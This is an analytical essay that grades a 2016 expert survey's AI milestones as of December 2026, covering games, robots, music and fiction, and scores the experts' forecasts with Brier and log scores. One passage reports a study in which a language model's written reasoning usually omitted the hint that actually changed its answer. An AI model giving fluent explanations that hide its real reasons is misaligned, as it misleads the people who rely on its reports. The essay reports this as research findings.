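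Researchers demonstrated early that a system could make new views from a video. In 2020, researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and UC San Diego published neural radiance fields, a method that trains a small network to reproduce photographs of a scene and can then render the scene from positions where no camera stood. By 2021 other groups had applied the idea to video and to whole rooms. The survey's example is a walk through a house along a very different path from the one in the original film. The new path may pass corners that the camera never saw, which the system then has to invent. Plausible inventions are enough, because the survey specifies only a "realistic" video.

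Whether software has matched people at transcription depends on which people it is compared with. In October 2016, a few months after the survey, Microsoft announced that its software made no more errors than professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded phone calls. Those calls were fairly clear, and the accents were mostly American. Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, was the first widely available system that stayed accurate across different accents and with background noise. On a small set of recordings, its error rate was within a fraction of a percentage point of the rate for professional human transcription services.

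The survey's milestone required only a typical person's level of speech recognition, which is lower than a professional's, but in noise, where people do comparatively well. Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff tested this in 2024 by playing sentences in noise to British listeners and to speech-recognition systems. The largest version of Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except the noise of a busy pub, where the two were about equal. The milestone therefore counts as demonstrated, although a stricter critic could require systems to follow several people talking at once around a dinner table, which is harder but goes beyond the "noisy environment" the survey mentioned.

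Reading aloud has nearly the opposite problem, because the survey called for an expert judge. In 2017 listeners rated Google's Tacotron 2 almost as highly as professional recordings, but only for single sentences. In a 2025 experiment, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that people took a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time, and recognized AI speech as AI only about 60% of the time. The listeners were members of the public and the clips were short. An expert who hears a whole passage has more clues, such as emphasis that does not fit the meaning or emotion that never changes. Commercial systems in late 2026 probably pass with a well-chosen passage of narration. A blind test with sound engineers or voice directors would show whether they do.

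### Explaining a machine's moves

Alexander counted the last of the 19 milestones as reached in 2022, when ChatGPT could comment on a chess move in clear, friendly language. The survey's definition required an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", which is an easy standard to meet if the layman's feeling is the only test.

But the explanation has to be of "the machine's choice of moves", and a fluent account of a move may have nothing to do with why the machine made it. Suppose a chess program sacrifices a knight, and a language model, given the position, writes that the sacrifice opens a line against the king. That may be true, and it may be why a good player would have made the move. The chess program, however, chose it because a search through millions of positions gave it the highest value, and the line against the king may have played no part in that value. A layman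 reading the explanation has no way to tell whether it gives the program's actual reason.

Language models have the same problem when they explain their answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the correct answer into questions and looked for cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about a quarter of those cases, and its other explanations read well but left out the actual cause.

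Researchers can sometimes find the actual cause of a program's moves. A team at Google DeepMind extracted patterns from the internal workings of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. These patterns guided its play, but human players did not seem to know them. Four top grandmasters studied examples and then got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions, which is good evidence that the patterns were real. But the work required a research team and the grandmasters to explain a few ideas from one program in one game. That falls far short of explaining play in "any computer game" to a layman.

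The verdict of "probably feasible" therefore rests on the literal wording, which doesn't require the explanations to be accurate. A leading lab could certainly build a system that produces satisfying explanations across many games. If the explanations also had to be true, the right verdict would be "not shown".

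## What happened by December 2026: games, robots, songs and novels

The other 13 milestones involve games, robots, songs and fiction, and AI has done less well on them. By December 2026 it had clearly reached three. Another six were probably feasible, and the last four had not been demonstrated.

In 2023, Alexander counted only poker as reached among these 13. The street race has been reached since. The third, beating professional testers at Atari games, had already happened by 2023, but whether it counts depends on how one reads the wording.

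| Milestone, with the survey's conditions | Even chance by | Chance within ten years | Verdict | First convincing evidence, or closest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, given a video of the screen | 2021 | 70% | Probably feasible | AlphaStar, 2019 (partial) |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | Around the end of 2024 | 10% | Not shown | Programs trained on millions of games |
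| Play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of game time; training on other games allowed | 2026 | 25% | Not shown | Agents with some skill in unfamiliar games, 2025 |
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players | 2020 | 90% | Probably feasible | No known win over the best players |
| Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 2026 | 50% | Demonstrated | Agent57, March 2020 |
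| Outperform novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge | 2021 | 40% | Probably feasible | EfficientZero, after two hours of play, 2021 (partial) |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | Demonstrated | Pluribus, July 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | Around the end of 2021 | 55% | Probably feasible | Robots that fold well but slowly, 2022–25 (partial) |
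| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 30% | Demonstrated | Beijing half marathon, April 2026 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, with non-specialized hardware | 2026 | 57.5% | Not shown | Robots that build small brick structures, 2025 |
| Compose a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, and output it as audio | 2026 | 27.5% | Probably feasible | Songs on narrower Billboard charts, 2025 (partial) |
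| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a particular artist's new song | 2026 | 60% | Probably feasible | Songs with cloned voices, 2023 (partial) |
| Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2046 | 1% | Not shown | Short passages that trained writers preferred, 2025 |

### Poker and Atari

In July 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published results for Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Over 12 days it played 10,000 hands against changing groups of five professionals, who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After an adjustment for luck, it won about five big blinds per hundred hands, which is a wide margin among professionals (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Alexander reports that all three judges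 of the milestone accepted the result.

Pluribus's match was not a tournament, and everyone began each hand with the same number of chips. In the World Series, the forced bets keep rising, some players have far more chips than others, and anyone who runs out is eliminated. Prizes depend on finishing position, so folding is sometimes right even with a hand that would be worth playing for cash. But short stacks leave a player with fewer decisions, which makes good play easier to compute, and researchers had worked out near-optimal strategies for the end of small tournaments a decade before the match.

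The milestone also required a program only to play "well enough to win", and one that beats elite professionals over 10,000 hands meets that standard. The main event has drawn around ten thousand entrants in recent years, so even the best professional has well under a 1% chance of winning it, and an amateur, Chris Moneymaker, won in 2003.

The survey's Atari milestone was to beat a professional game tester, which is easier than it sounds. For a 2015 paper, DeepMind had a tester practice each game for about two hours, and scores from such testers became the field's usual human baseline. In March 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat that baseline on all 57 games in the standard collection, using one learning method and no information about any game's rules. This met the milestone as the survey worded it, six years before the even-chance date. Alexander's table shortens the milestone to beating "the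 best human Atari players", which Agent57 did not do, since record scores on many games are far above the testers'.

The survey's respondents probably took "all" to mean all the games in the collection. The survey told them that an earlier DeepMind program had outperformed testers on 47% of games, a figure that refers to 49 games from the collection, and most of them knew this research. Several hundred Atari games lie outside the collection, so someone who takes "all" literally could still object.

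### What AlphaStar received and whom it beat

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player runs an economy and commands an army in real time while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind nearly reached the milestone within three years of the survey. In January 2019 an early version of its program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. According to DeepMind (2019), that version took its input from "the raw game interface", as a list of units and their properties, rather than from the screen. MaNa then won a game against a version that had to move its view around the map as people do.

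Later that year DeepMind announced a version with tighter limits and described it as "viewing the world through a camera". This version still didn't meet the survey's condition about video. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that AlphaStar still received an overview map and a list of units, so it never had to recognize a tank from its picture. The camera limited where AlphaStar could aim some actions and how much the list revealed about enemy units outside the view.

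AlphaStar also did not beat the best players at least half the time. Three AlphaStar agents, one for each of the game's races, played anonymously on the public servers, and their ratings put them above 99.8% of ranked players. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* puts the program in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in Europe, so more than a hundred people could have been at its level or above, and adds that it could not beat the very best. Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, lost most of a short series against it at a convention that November, but he was using an unfamiliar keyboard and mouse.

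Anonymous games may also have made the program look stronger than it was. Vinyals and colleagues point out that such games do not directly measure how vulnerable it would be to opponents who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. Such weaknesses can be severe. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, used a trick discovered by another program to win 14 of 15 games against a Go program that was far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

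To complete this task, a lab would have to add vision and make the program somewhat stronger. Adding vision looks easier, because the game can produce endless screenshots, each with a correct list of the units in it. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that a program trained with far less computing than AlphaStar could compete with expert players, and in 2023 a team at Tencent described its own successor program as superhuman. Letting the program act faster would not necessarily make it stronger. When Vinyals and colleagues raised the limit on actions in a simplified setup, the program got worse, possibly because it spent its training on fine control of units instead of strategy. Even so, a leading lab could probably do both by mid-2027.

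### Learning from very little play

Three of the game milestones limit how much a system may practice, and progress on these has been slower. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, played 4.9 million games against itself before it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu designed to learn efficiently, still used about 4 million games in its main training run in 2019. It probably passed the best humans well before the end of that run, but the Go milestone allows only about 50,000 games.

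The milestone has a possible loophole, because the survey limited how many games a program could play but not how many positions it could examine. A program could stop at every move of its 50,000 games, examine millions of continuations, and train on what it found. Whether those continuations count as extra games is debatable, and no lab has published a serious attempt. Respondents also disagreed about when the milestone would be reached. Those who gave dates saw an even chance by the end of 2024, while those who gave probabilities saw only a 10% chance within ten years of the survey. The averaged curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to both groups reached an even chance nearly 18 years after the survey. The milestone is rated "not shown" for now, though a determined lab might well reach it.

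The gap is smaller on Atari. EfficientZero, which researchers in China and the United States published in 2021, learned each of 26 games from two hours of play. Its median score was 109% of the human baseline, so it beat the baseline on at least half of the games. The survey allowed only twenty minutes, a sixth of that time, but it compared the system with novices rather than practiced testers. It also ruled out only knowledge of the specific game, so a lab could train its system on hundreds of others first. These two advantages probably make up for the shorter practice time.

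The random-game milestone is harder to judge. It allows training on other games, and a human novice can't get good at anything difficult in ten minutes, so the standard is low. But the system has to meet it in any randomly chosen game, from a puzzle to a flight simulator. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, could follow instructions in some 3D games it had not trained on, though less reliably than in familiar ones. Earlier that year Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, but it took hundreds of hours, and its training data must have included many guides to the game.

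The most direct test came in July 2025, when the ARC Prize Foundation released a preview of ARC-AGI-3, a set of small original games with no instructions. People worked out the rules within minutes, but the leading language models of the time made almost no progress. Models have improved greatly since then, and because the survey limited only game time, a lab could also pause the game while its model thinks. Even so, the milestone also covers difficult games, so showing that a system has reached it would take a test on a large random sample of games rather than a few successes.

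### Angry Birds and the games that labs left behind

The milestone that respondents were most confident about was Angry Birds, a game in which players fling birds from a catapult at towers of blocks. The survey cited an annual contest, AIBIRDS, in which programs try levels they have not seen before. The contest began in 2012 and has often included a match against people, who kept winning. Alexander noted in 2023 that the game remained "unconquered". That year, researchers at the Australian National University published a benchmark of Angry Birds-style physics puzzles, on which people also did much better than every program tested. No widely known result since then shows a program beating the best players.

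The game looks well within a leading lab's reach, but no large lab has made a serious public attempt. Each shot requires little more than choosing an angle, a strength and when to tap the screen. The score is clear, and a lab could write a close copy of the game and train a program on millions of generated levels. The contestants were mostly small university teams, some made up of students, and they had to work from screenshots of a commercial game whose physics they could not inspect.

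Labs lost interest in most games of this kind at about the time AlphaStar appeared. OpenAI retired its Dota 2 program in 2019 after it beat the world champions, and DeepMind moved much of its effort to science and later to language models. Meta's 2022 program for the negotiation game Diplomacy was one exception. But for most of the ten years that the survey covered, researchers who wanted attention or funding were more likely to get it by working on something other than Angry Birds.

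A result from 2026 suggests how much research attention matters. Generals.io is a browser game in which players expand across a grid and search for the enemy's general with most of the map hidden. It has a devoted following but had attracted little research. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent trained by playing against itself won 946 of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings during its time on the site. It was also significantly ahead of each of the two strongest human players. This happened because researchers decided to work on the game, not because anyone had discovered a new principle.

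However, almost any failed forecast can be explained by a loss of interest, so that explanation should count only where there is some sign that too little effort was the reason. There is such a sign for Angry Birds and StarCraft, because programs have beaten people at games at least as complicated. The explanation is much weaker for tasks that well-funded companies have spent years trying to automate, such as laundry.

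### The street race

Running robots improved quickly once more money went into them. In 2021 Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State University, ran 5 km outdoors in about 53 minutes, the pace of a brisk walk. In April 2025 the fastest robot in Beijing's first humanoid half marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later a robot called Lightning, from the phone maker Honor, won the second race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). That is faster than the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

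The survey specified 5 km. Lightning ran 21.1 km, but it must have covered at least one 5 km stretch faster than the men's road record. That record is 12:49, which Berihu Aregawi ran in Barcelona in December 2021, as reported in World Athletics' *Ratified* (2022). Four runs at that pace would cover 20 km in 51:16, and Lightning finished the full 21.1 km in less time than that. Its average over the whole course, including a fall, was 11:57 per 5 km.

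Lightning steered itself. Remote control would have been a more serious objection, because a robot driven by a human is weak evidence of what AI can do. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that a remote-controlled robot, also from Honor, finished even faster, in 48:19. The organizers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised this one to almost 58 minutes. The milestone does not depend on how one treats that robot.

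Battery swaps hardly affect the comparison with the survey. The rules allowed them, and a judge followed each robot and recorded them. But the 2025 winner changed its battery only three times in nearly three hours, so a robot built for a 12-minute race should manage on one charge. The fall by the robot Lightning also matters little. It hit a barricade near the finish and people had to help it up, but by then it had run about four times the distance the survey required.

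Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, called the event "just a stupid publicity stunt" in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). The robots had their own lane, a course mapped in advance and support crews behind them. Brooks is right that this is very different from running safely through a crowd, but the survey specified a race, and races normally have closed roads and a known route. None of the world's fastest runners took part, but a robot that beats their record pace would have beaten them.

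Four months later the margin was larger. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August, a robot ran 1,500 meters in 2:21.64, compared with 6:34.40 for the best robot a year before (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026, *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on*). The men's world record is 3:26. Alan Fern, who helped build Cassie, told Scientific American that the improvement came from "good old-fashioned engineering and investment" and not from any scientific advance. The Beijing race had grown from about 20 teams to more than 100 in a year.

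### Laundry and LEGO

Robots have been able to fold laundry since at least 2010, when one at the University of California, Berkeley took about 25 minutes per towel. By 2022 another Berkeley system could fold 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour. In 2025 the startup Dyna Robotics had a robot fold napkins for a full day with a success rate above 99%, at about 60% of human speed. Napkins are the easiest items to fold, however. A store employee can fold a T-shirt in well under half a minute.

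Robots that handle many kinds of clothing are slower still. Physical Intelligence, one of the best-funded robotics startups, showed its robots folding varied laundry in 2024 and later in unfamiliar homes, but not at the speed of a practiced person. The home event at the August games included clothes, tidying and other chores. Zhang and colleagues report that a full run by the winning company's robot took more than 20 minutes. The robot was visibly slow, though the run covered too many tasks to show how long folding took.

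The case for "probably feasible" rests on the survey's wording, which required non-specialized hardware for LEGO but not for laundry. Industrial machines already fold hundreds of shirts an hour once a person has laid each one in position, and the German company Sewts sells robots that pick up towels and feed them into such machines. A lab could therefore automate the loading step for shirts and trousers and leave the folding to existing equipment. This is less impressive than what most respondents probably imagined. If the task required a general-purpose robot, the verdict would be much closer to "not shown".

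The LEGO milestone doesn't allow this kind of shortcut, and it is harder still because the robot must be able to assemble any set. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon have had pairs of robot arms assemble small brick models, and in 2025 the startup Generalist showed robots copying a small structure that a person had just built. But commercial sets have hundreds or thousands of pieces, including gears, flexible tubes, stickers and parts a few millimeters wide. The robot also has to work from pictures that often show a step from only one side.

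Small error rates add up over a long build. Suppose that a robot places each piece correctly 99.9% of the time and never notices its mistakes. Its chance of finishing a set of 1,000 pieces without an error is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37,$$

and for 10,000 pieces it is less than one in 20,000. A good robot would notice and correct most errors, as people do, but this requires it to check its work, pull pieces apart and start a section again. There is no public evidence of a robot doing all this with an ordinary large set.

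The respondents got the order of the physical tasks wrong. They gave laundry a 55% chance and LEGO 57.5%, but the race only 30%. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American after the Beijing race that people make the same mistake when they assume outrunning a human is harder than folding clothes. The mistake is somewhat surprising among machine-learning researchers, although few of them worked on robots.

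### Songs

By 2024, AI music generators could produce complete songs with vocals, which meets the requirement for an audio file. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by the AI act Breaking Rust reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. That chart counts only paid downloads in one genre, and around 3,000 were enough to reach number one. "US Top 40" most naturally means the top 40 places on the Billboard Hot 100, which combines sales, radio play and streaming across all genres and is far harder to enter.

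Xania Monet, another AI act, appeared at number 30 on Adult R&B Airplay, a Billboard radio chart, the same autumn. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses the generator Suno to turn them into recordings. Her lyrics would disqualify these songs on a strict reading, since the system had to compose the song itself. But generators can also write lyrics, and pop songs don't generally need a poet's skill to chart.

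A song can be "good enough" to be a hit without becoming one. In an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, more than 14,000 people downloaded unknown songs in several parallel online markets where they could see what others had chosen. The same song could do well in one market and poorly in another, although the best-liked songs rarely failed completely. A typical hit also has a famous singer and a record company behind it. A fair test would give an AI song the same promotion as a human one. A lab with a year could generate thousands of songs, test them on listeners and promote the best. In a 2025 poll for the streaming service Deezer, 97% of people failed to identify which of three tracks were AI-generated. The songs only needed to sound human, which is a lower standard than sounding like a hit, so "probably feasible" is a better description than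 "demonstrated".

The task of imitating a particular artist is more clearly defined. "Heart on My Sleeve", an anonymous song from April 2023 with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd, fooled many listeners before streaming services removed it, but a person had written and produced it. That spring someone also sold collectors of unreleased music fake Frank Ocean recordings with a cloned voice for several thousand dollars. Those buyers were the kind of experienced listeners described in the survey, but again only the voice clearly came from AI.

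By late 2026 a generator trained on one singer's whole catalog could probably supply the tune, words and production as well. The large music companies have sued AI firms for training on their recordings, and the main generators refuse requests that name an artist, so the reasons for the lack of a public demonstration are more legal than technical. Devoted Taylor Swift fans would still be hard to fool, because they notice how her songs refer to one another, and it is unclear whether they could identify the generated song in a blind test.

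### A bestselling book

No novel written by AI is known to have reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. As with songs, a novel can be good enough without selling well, and many books reach the list because their authors are already famous. If the standard is the prose of the weakest recent bestseller, current models may well be able to write a chapter that meets it.

In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked AI models and writers from graduate programs to write shorter passages, of up to about 450 words, in the style of well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models worked from prompts alone, but preferred the AI versions when the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works. This is good evidence that AI can write an attractive page, and it also supports the verdict on imitating a singer.

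A novel, however, has to keep a reader interested for several hundred pages, and a study of excerpts cannot show whether the plot keeps moving or the characters stay interesting. Many people have had the tools and a financial motive to try, since self-publishing is cheap and a bestseller can earn a lot of money. Some may have succeeded and kept quiet. This is probably the most likely of the four "not shown" verdicts to change before the end of June 2027, but the evidence was still missing in December 2026.

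### What slowed these tasks down

Most of the language milestones in the survey drew on text, which already existed in vast amounts. There is no comparable record of how fingers press on cloth or plastic bricks, so robotics companies have had to collect that data themselves, often by having people steer the robots. Laundry and StarCraft also require speed, which is hard to get from a large model that thinks before each action. The survey's conditions for Go and the two timed game milestones ruled out the practice that made earlier programs strong.

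Running needed a body and speed as well, yet robots now do it faster than people. Simulation explains much of the difference. Cassie learned to run in a physics simulator, where a robot can fall over millions of times without damage, and Fern thinks Lightning's makers probably used the same approach. A road is fairly easy to simulate, unlike a crumpled shirt. Atari and poker also allowed unlimited practice and gave an exact score. Angry Birds would too, which is the main reason to expect that a lab could beat it.

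AI developers have plenty of songs and novels to train models on, but no exact way to score new ones. A program can check a proof in Lean or count the points in a game, but someone has to publish a novel to find out whether it sells, and sales depend partly on the cover, the publicity and the author's name.

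## Scoring the ten-year forecasts

By December 2026 AI had reached 13 of the 32 milestones on the strict count and 28 on the generous count. The ten-year probabilities from the 2016 survey add up to about 13, which matches the strict count. But a total can be right even if the individual forecasts are poor, because unexpected successes can offset unexpected failures. A better test is to score each forecast separately and average the scores.

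### The Brier score

The standard measure is the *Brier score*, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that forecasters gave milestone $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if AI reached it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

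The median ten-year probability for the school essay was 25%, and AI reached that milestone, so the forecast receives a penalty of $(0.25 - 1)^2 = 0.5625$. A 90% forecast receives a penalty of $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$ if AI misses the milestone, but only 0.01 if AI reaches it. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks a task has a 70% chance should expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%.

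The simplest benchmark is a forecaster who gives everything a 50% chance. The penalty is then 0.25 whether or not each event happens, so the score is always 0.25. A forecaster who picks probabilities at random between 0% and 100% scores about 0.33 on average.

A harder benchmark to beat is a forecaster who knows the final share of successes, called the *base rate*, and gives that probability to every task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that this forecaster scores $b(1-b)$ if the share is $b$. That is 0.25 when half of the tasks succeed but only 0.09 when nine in ten do. Nobody knew the base rate in 2016, so the experts could have done well without matching this benchmark. Beating it would be good evidence that they could tell which tasks would succeed.

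Scores on different sets of questions are not comparable, because they depend so much on the base rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) gives a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. But about half of the questions in an earlier version of the benchmark they were tested on came from a database of armed conflicts, so we can't use their score to judge what a good score would be on questions about laundry and theorems.

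### Levermore's scoring in 2023

Because it was too early to score the ten-year probabilities, Levermore (2023) scored the fixed-probabilities answers at 5.5 years. Levermore estimated that the experts had expected AI to reach about nine milestones by then, and judged that it had reached ten, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. Levermore concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job". Their Brier score was 0.19, which Levermore soon revised to 0.21.

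The revision came out of a discussion under Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). Alexander, who was grading the same survey, questioned several verdicts, and Levermore changed two of them. StarCraft went from reached to not reached, and explaining a machine's moves went from not reached to reached, so the number reached stayed at ten. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because Levermore had counted that forecast as 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the milestone was reached. The forecast on explaining moves had counted as 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, and that increase, averaged over the 32 milestones, accounts for the whole revision.

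The essay milestone could have changed the score by the same amount again. Levermore had counted it as not reached, partly because of ChatGPT's poor early grades. A reader of the post on LessWrong had a history teacher mark a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, which got 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high grade. After seeing what Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could do, Levermore agreed that it met the standard, but did not change the score because Bing had come out too late. Counting the milestone as reached would have raised the experts' score to 0.24.

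Levermore also had to decide what the experts' probability was at 5.5 years, and rounded down to the nearest of 10%, 50% and 90%. For the Python milestone, the medians were 3 years for a 10% chance and 10 years for a 50% chance, so Levermore used 10%. A straight line between those two points would give 24%. Rounding down made the forecasts look more pessimistic about AI than they were, and Levermore thought it penalized the experts unfairly.

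Rounding down hurt the experts' score on tasks that AI had reached, such as Python, but helped it on the 22 tasks that Levermore judged not to have been reached. For translation, it turned a probability of about 35% into 10%, which cut the penalty from 0.12 to 0.01. Using straight-line interpolation instead for all 32 milestones gives a score of 0.22, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 from giving every milestone a 50% chance, one of Levermore's benchmarks, but it is no real improvement on the base rate. Ten of the 32 milestones (31%) were met, and someone who had given every milestone that probability would also have scored 0.21.

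Levermore shifted the forecast dates to test whether the experts had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Making every date 1.5 times as far away worsened the score to 0.26, and bringing every date closer by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. A factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for earlier ones. This suggests that the experts were about right on the general pace up to early 2023. But because of rounding, a small shift in the dates can change the forecasts sharply. Five milestones had even-chance dates of 5 or 5.5 years, so making every date a fifth further away would cut all five forecasts from 50% to 10%.

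Levermore also randomly reassigned the dates among the milestones and got a score of 0.31. That was a single random draw, and it scored worse than average. With the same rounding and verdicts, the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27. The experts still did better than that, so their view of which tasks would come first had some value, but their advantage over random ordering was about half what the single draw suggested.

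### Too early or too late

Alexander used a simpler test. If forecasters are good at choosing the date by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, about as many events should happen before those dates as after them. Alexander counted six milestones that the experts had expected too early and six that they had expected too late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

Alexander's table clearly shows six milestones that arrived earlier than the experts expected, including transcription, Python and open-ended questions, all of which they had expected in 2026. The group they expected too early seems to contain eight milestones rather than six. Five were overdue in June 2023: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and learning Atari games in twenty minutes. The other three, grouping images, sorting lists and answering factoid questions, had arrived up to a year late.

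The count also depends on which of Alexander's tables is used. The first marks 11 milestones as reached. The second, which shows the same verdicts alongside a later survey, marks only nine. The nine exclude the 3D model from a video and the transcription of noisy speech. Both were reached earlier than forecast, so excluding them reduces the number of "too late" forecasts from six to four.

Timing matters even more. Fifteen milestones had an even-chance date in 2026, so in 2023 they could count as early successes or remain undecided, but they could not be overdue. The milestones with dates before 2023 were mostly games, chores and customer service, where progress had been slow. The balance between the two groups in June 2023 was therefore partly a coincidence of when Alexander looked. Only three of the 90% dates had passed by then, and Alexander noted that only one of them, for Angry Birds,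 had passed without success.

### What the ten-year probabilities implied

The ten-year answers need no rounding. The figures in the rest of this section are new calculations that combine the medians AI Impacts published with the verdicts in the two preceding sections.

The 32 medians add up to 12.9. If one person had given all 32 probabilities, their sum would be the number of successes that person expected, whether or not the tasks depended on one another. A sum of medians is a rougher guide, because a group's average expectation is the sum of the means. If five people give a task chances of 1%, 1%, 5%, 30% and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 19%. Means tend to be higher than medians when answers are near 0%, because nobody can go below zero, and lower when answers are near 100%. Sixteen of the medians are below 50% and seven are above it, so the average respondent may have expected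 slightly more than 12.9 successes.

If the tasks were independent and the probabilities were right, the number of successes would usually fall between 8 and 18 by chance. The strict count of 13 is in the middle of that range, and the generous count of 28 is far above it.

But the tasks were not independent, since seven of the 13 demonstrated milestones depended on large language models, including translation, the essay, Python and the Putnam competition. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with forecasts about politics, where one election result can decide many questions. Someone in 2016 who did not foresee language models would have set many of these probabilities too low for the same reason. A count of 28 is therefore less surprising than it would be for 32 independent tasks, though it would still mean that the experts greatly underestimated progress.

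### The ten-year score

On the strict count, the experts' Brier score is 0.246. On the generous count it is 0.332.

| Forecast | Strict count (13 reached) | Generous count (28 reached) |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' medians | 0.246 | 0.332 |
| 50% for every milestone | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 40% for every milestone, the average of the experts' medians | 0.241 | 0.332 |
| The final base rate for every milestone (41% or 88%) | 0.241 | 0.109 |
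| The experts' medians, randomly reassigned (average) | 0.284 | 0.374 |
| Random probabilities (average) | 0.333 | 0.333 |

These scores are poor. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) converts Brier scores to a scale on which always saying 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. On this scale, the experts score 50.4% on the strict count, barely better than always saying 50%, and 42.4% on the generous count, about the same as random numbers.

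The comparison with a flat 40% forecast is perhaps the most useful, because it keeps the experts' overall level of optimism but removes their opinions about which tasks were easier. The flat forecast does slightly better than the experts on the strict count and equally well on the generous count. The experts did have some idea of which tasks were easier, since reassigning their probabilities at random makes the score clearly worse on both counts. On average they gave 45% to the milestones that AI had demonstrated and 37% to the rest. But their forecasts ranged from 1% to 90%, which was too wide a range for so small a difference, and this overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of what they knew.

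If the experts' probabilities had been exactly right, the forecasts would have scored about 0.20 on average. If the tasks were independent, luck would typically move that score by about 0.03 in either direction. The strict score is somewhat worse than this, and the generous score is much worse.

The survey questions were about feasibility, so a "probably feasible" milestone is a success if that verdict is correct. The strict count treats all 15 of these verdicts as wrong. If each instead has a 75% chance of being right, the experts' expected score is 0.31. It stays below 0.25 only if that chance is under about 5%, which is much too low for tasks like one-shot recognition and reading a passage aloud.

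Someone could count some of the 15 milestones as reached and reject others. Counting a milestone as reached improves the experts' score if they gave it a probability above 50% and worsens it if they gave it less. The combination most favorable to the experts accepts only StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and the imitation of a particular singer, and gives a score of 0.20. The least favorable rejects those four and accepts the nine milestones with probabilities below 50%, which gives 0.38. The most favorable combination is hard to defend because it implies that a lab could have built a system that folds laundry as fast as a store employee, but not one that learns a language from subtitled films.

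Ambiguous verdicts are common in scoring forecasts, but they are usually a smaller problem than here, where nearly half of the verdicts are open to dispute. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method of deciding how questions turned out. The verdict affects the score of every forecast except the nine of exactly 50%, which get the same score either way and so can't be used to judge how good the experts were.

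Paleka and colleagues recommend also checking results with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. With natural logarithms, and the sign reversed so that lower is better, always saying 50% scores 0.693 per question. The experts' forecasts scored 0.714 on the strict count and 0.922 on the generous one, both worse than always saying 50%.

This result is less flattering than Levermore's. The two are not directly comparable because they come from different halves of the sample, and the half that gave ten-year probabilities was often more cautious than the half that gave dates. But the results differ mainly because AI has progressed since early 2023. Most of the forecasts of 10–40% still looked reasonable then, because AI had not yet reached most of those milestones. Many of the same tasks are now done or within a lab's reach.

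### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The table below groups the milestones by their ten-year forecasts.

| Ten-year forecast | Milestones | Average forecast | Reached, strict count | Reached, generous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | 4 | 5% | 1 (25%) | 2 (50%) |
| 20–30% | 9 | 26% | 2 (22%) | 8 (89%) |
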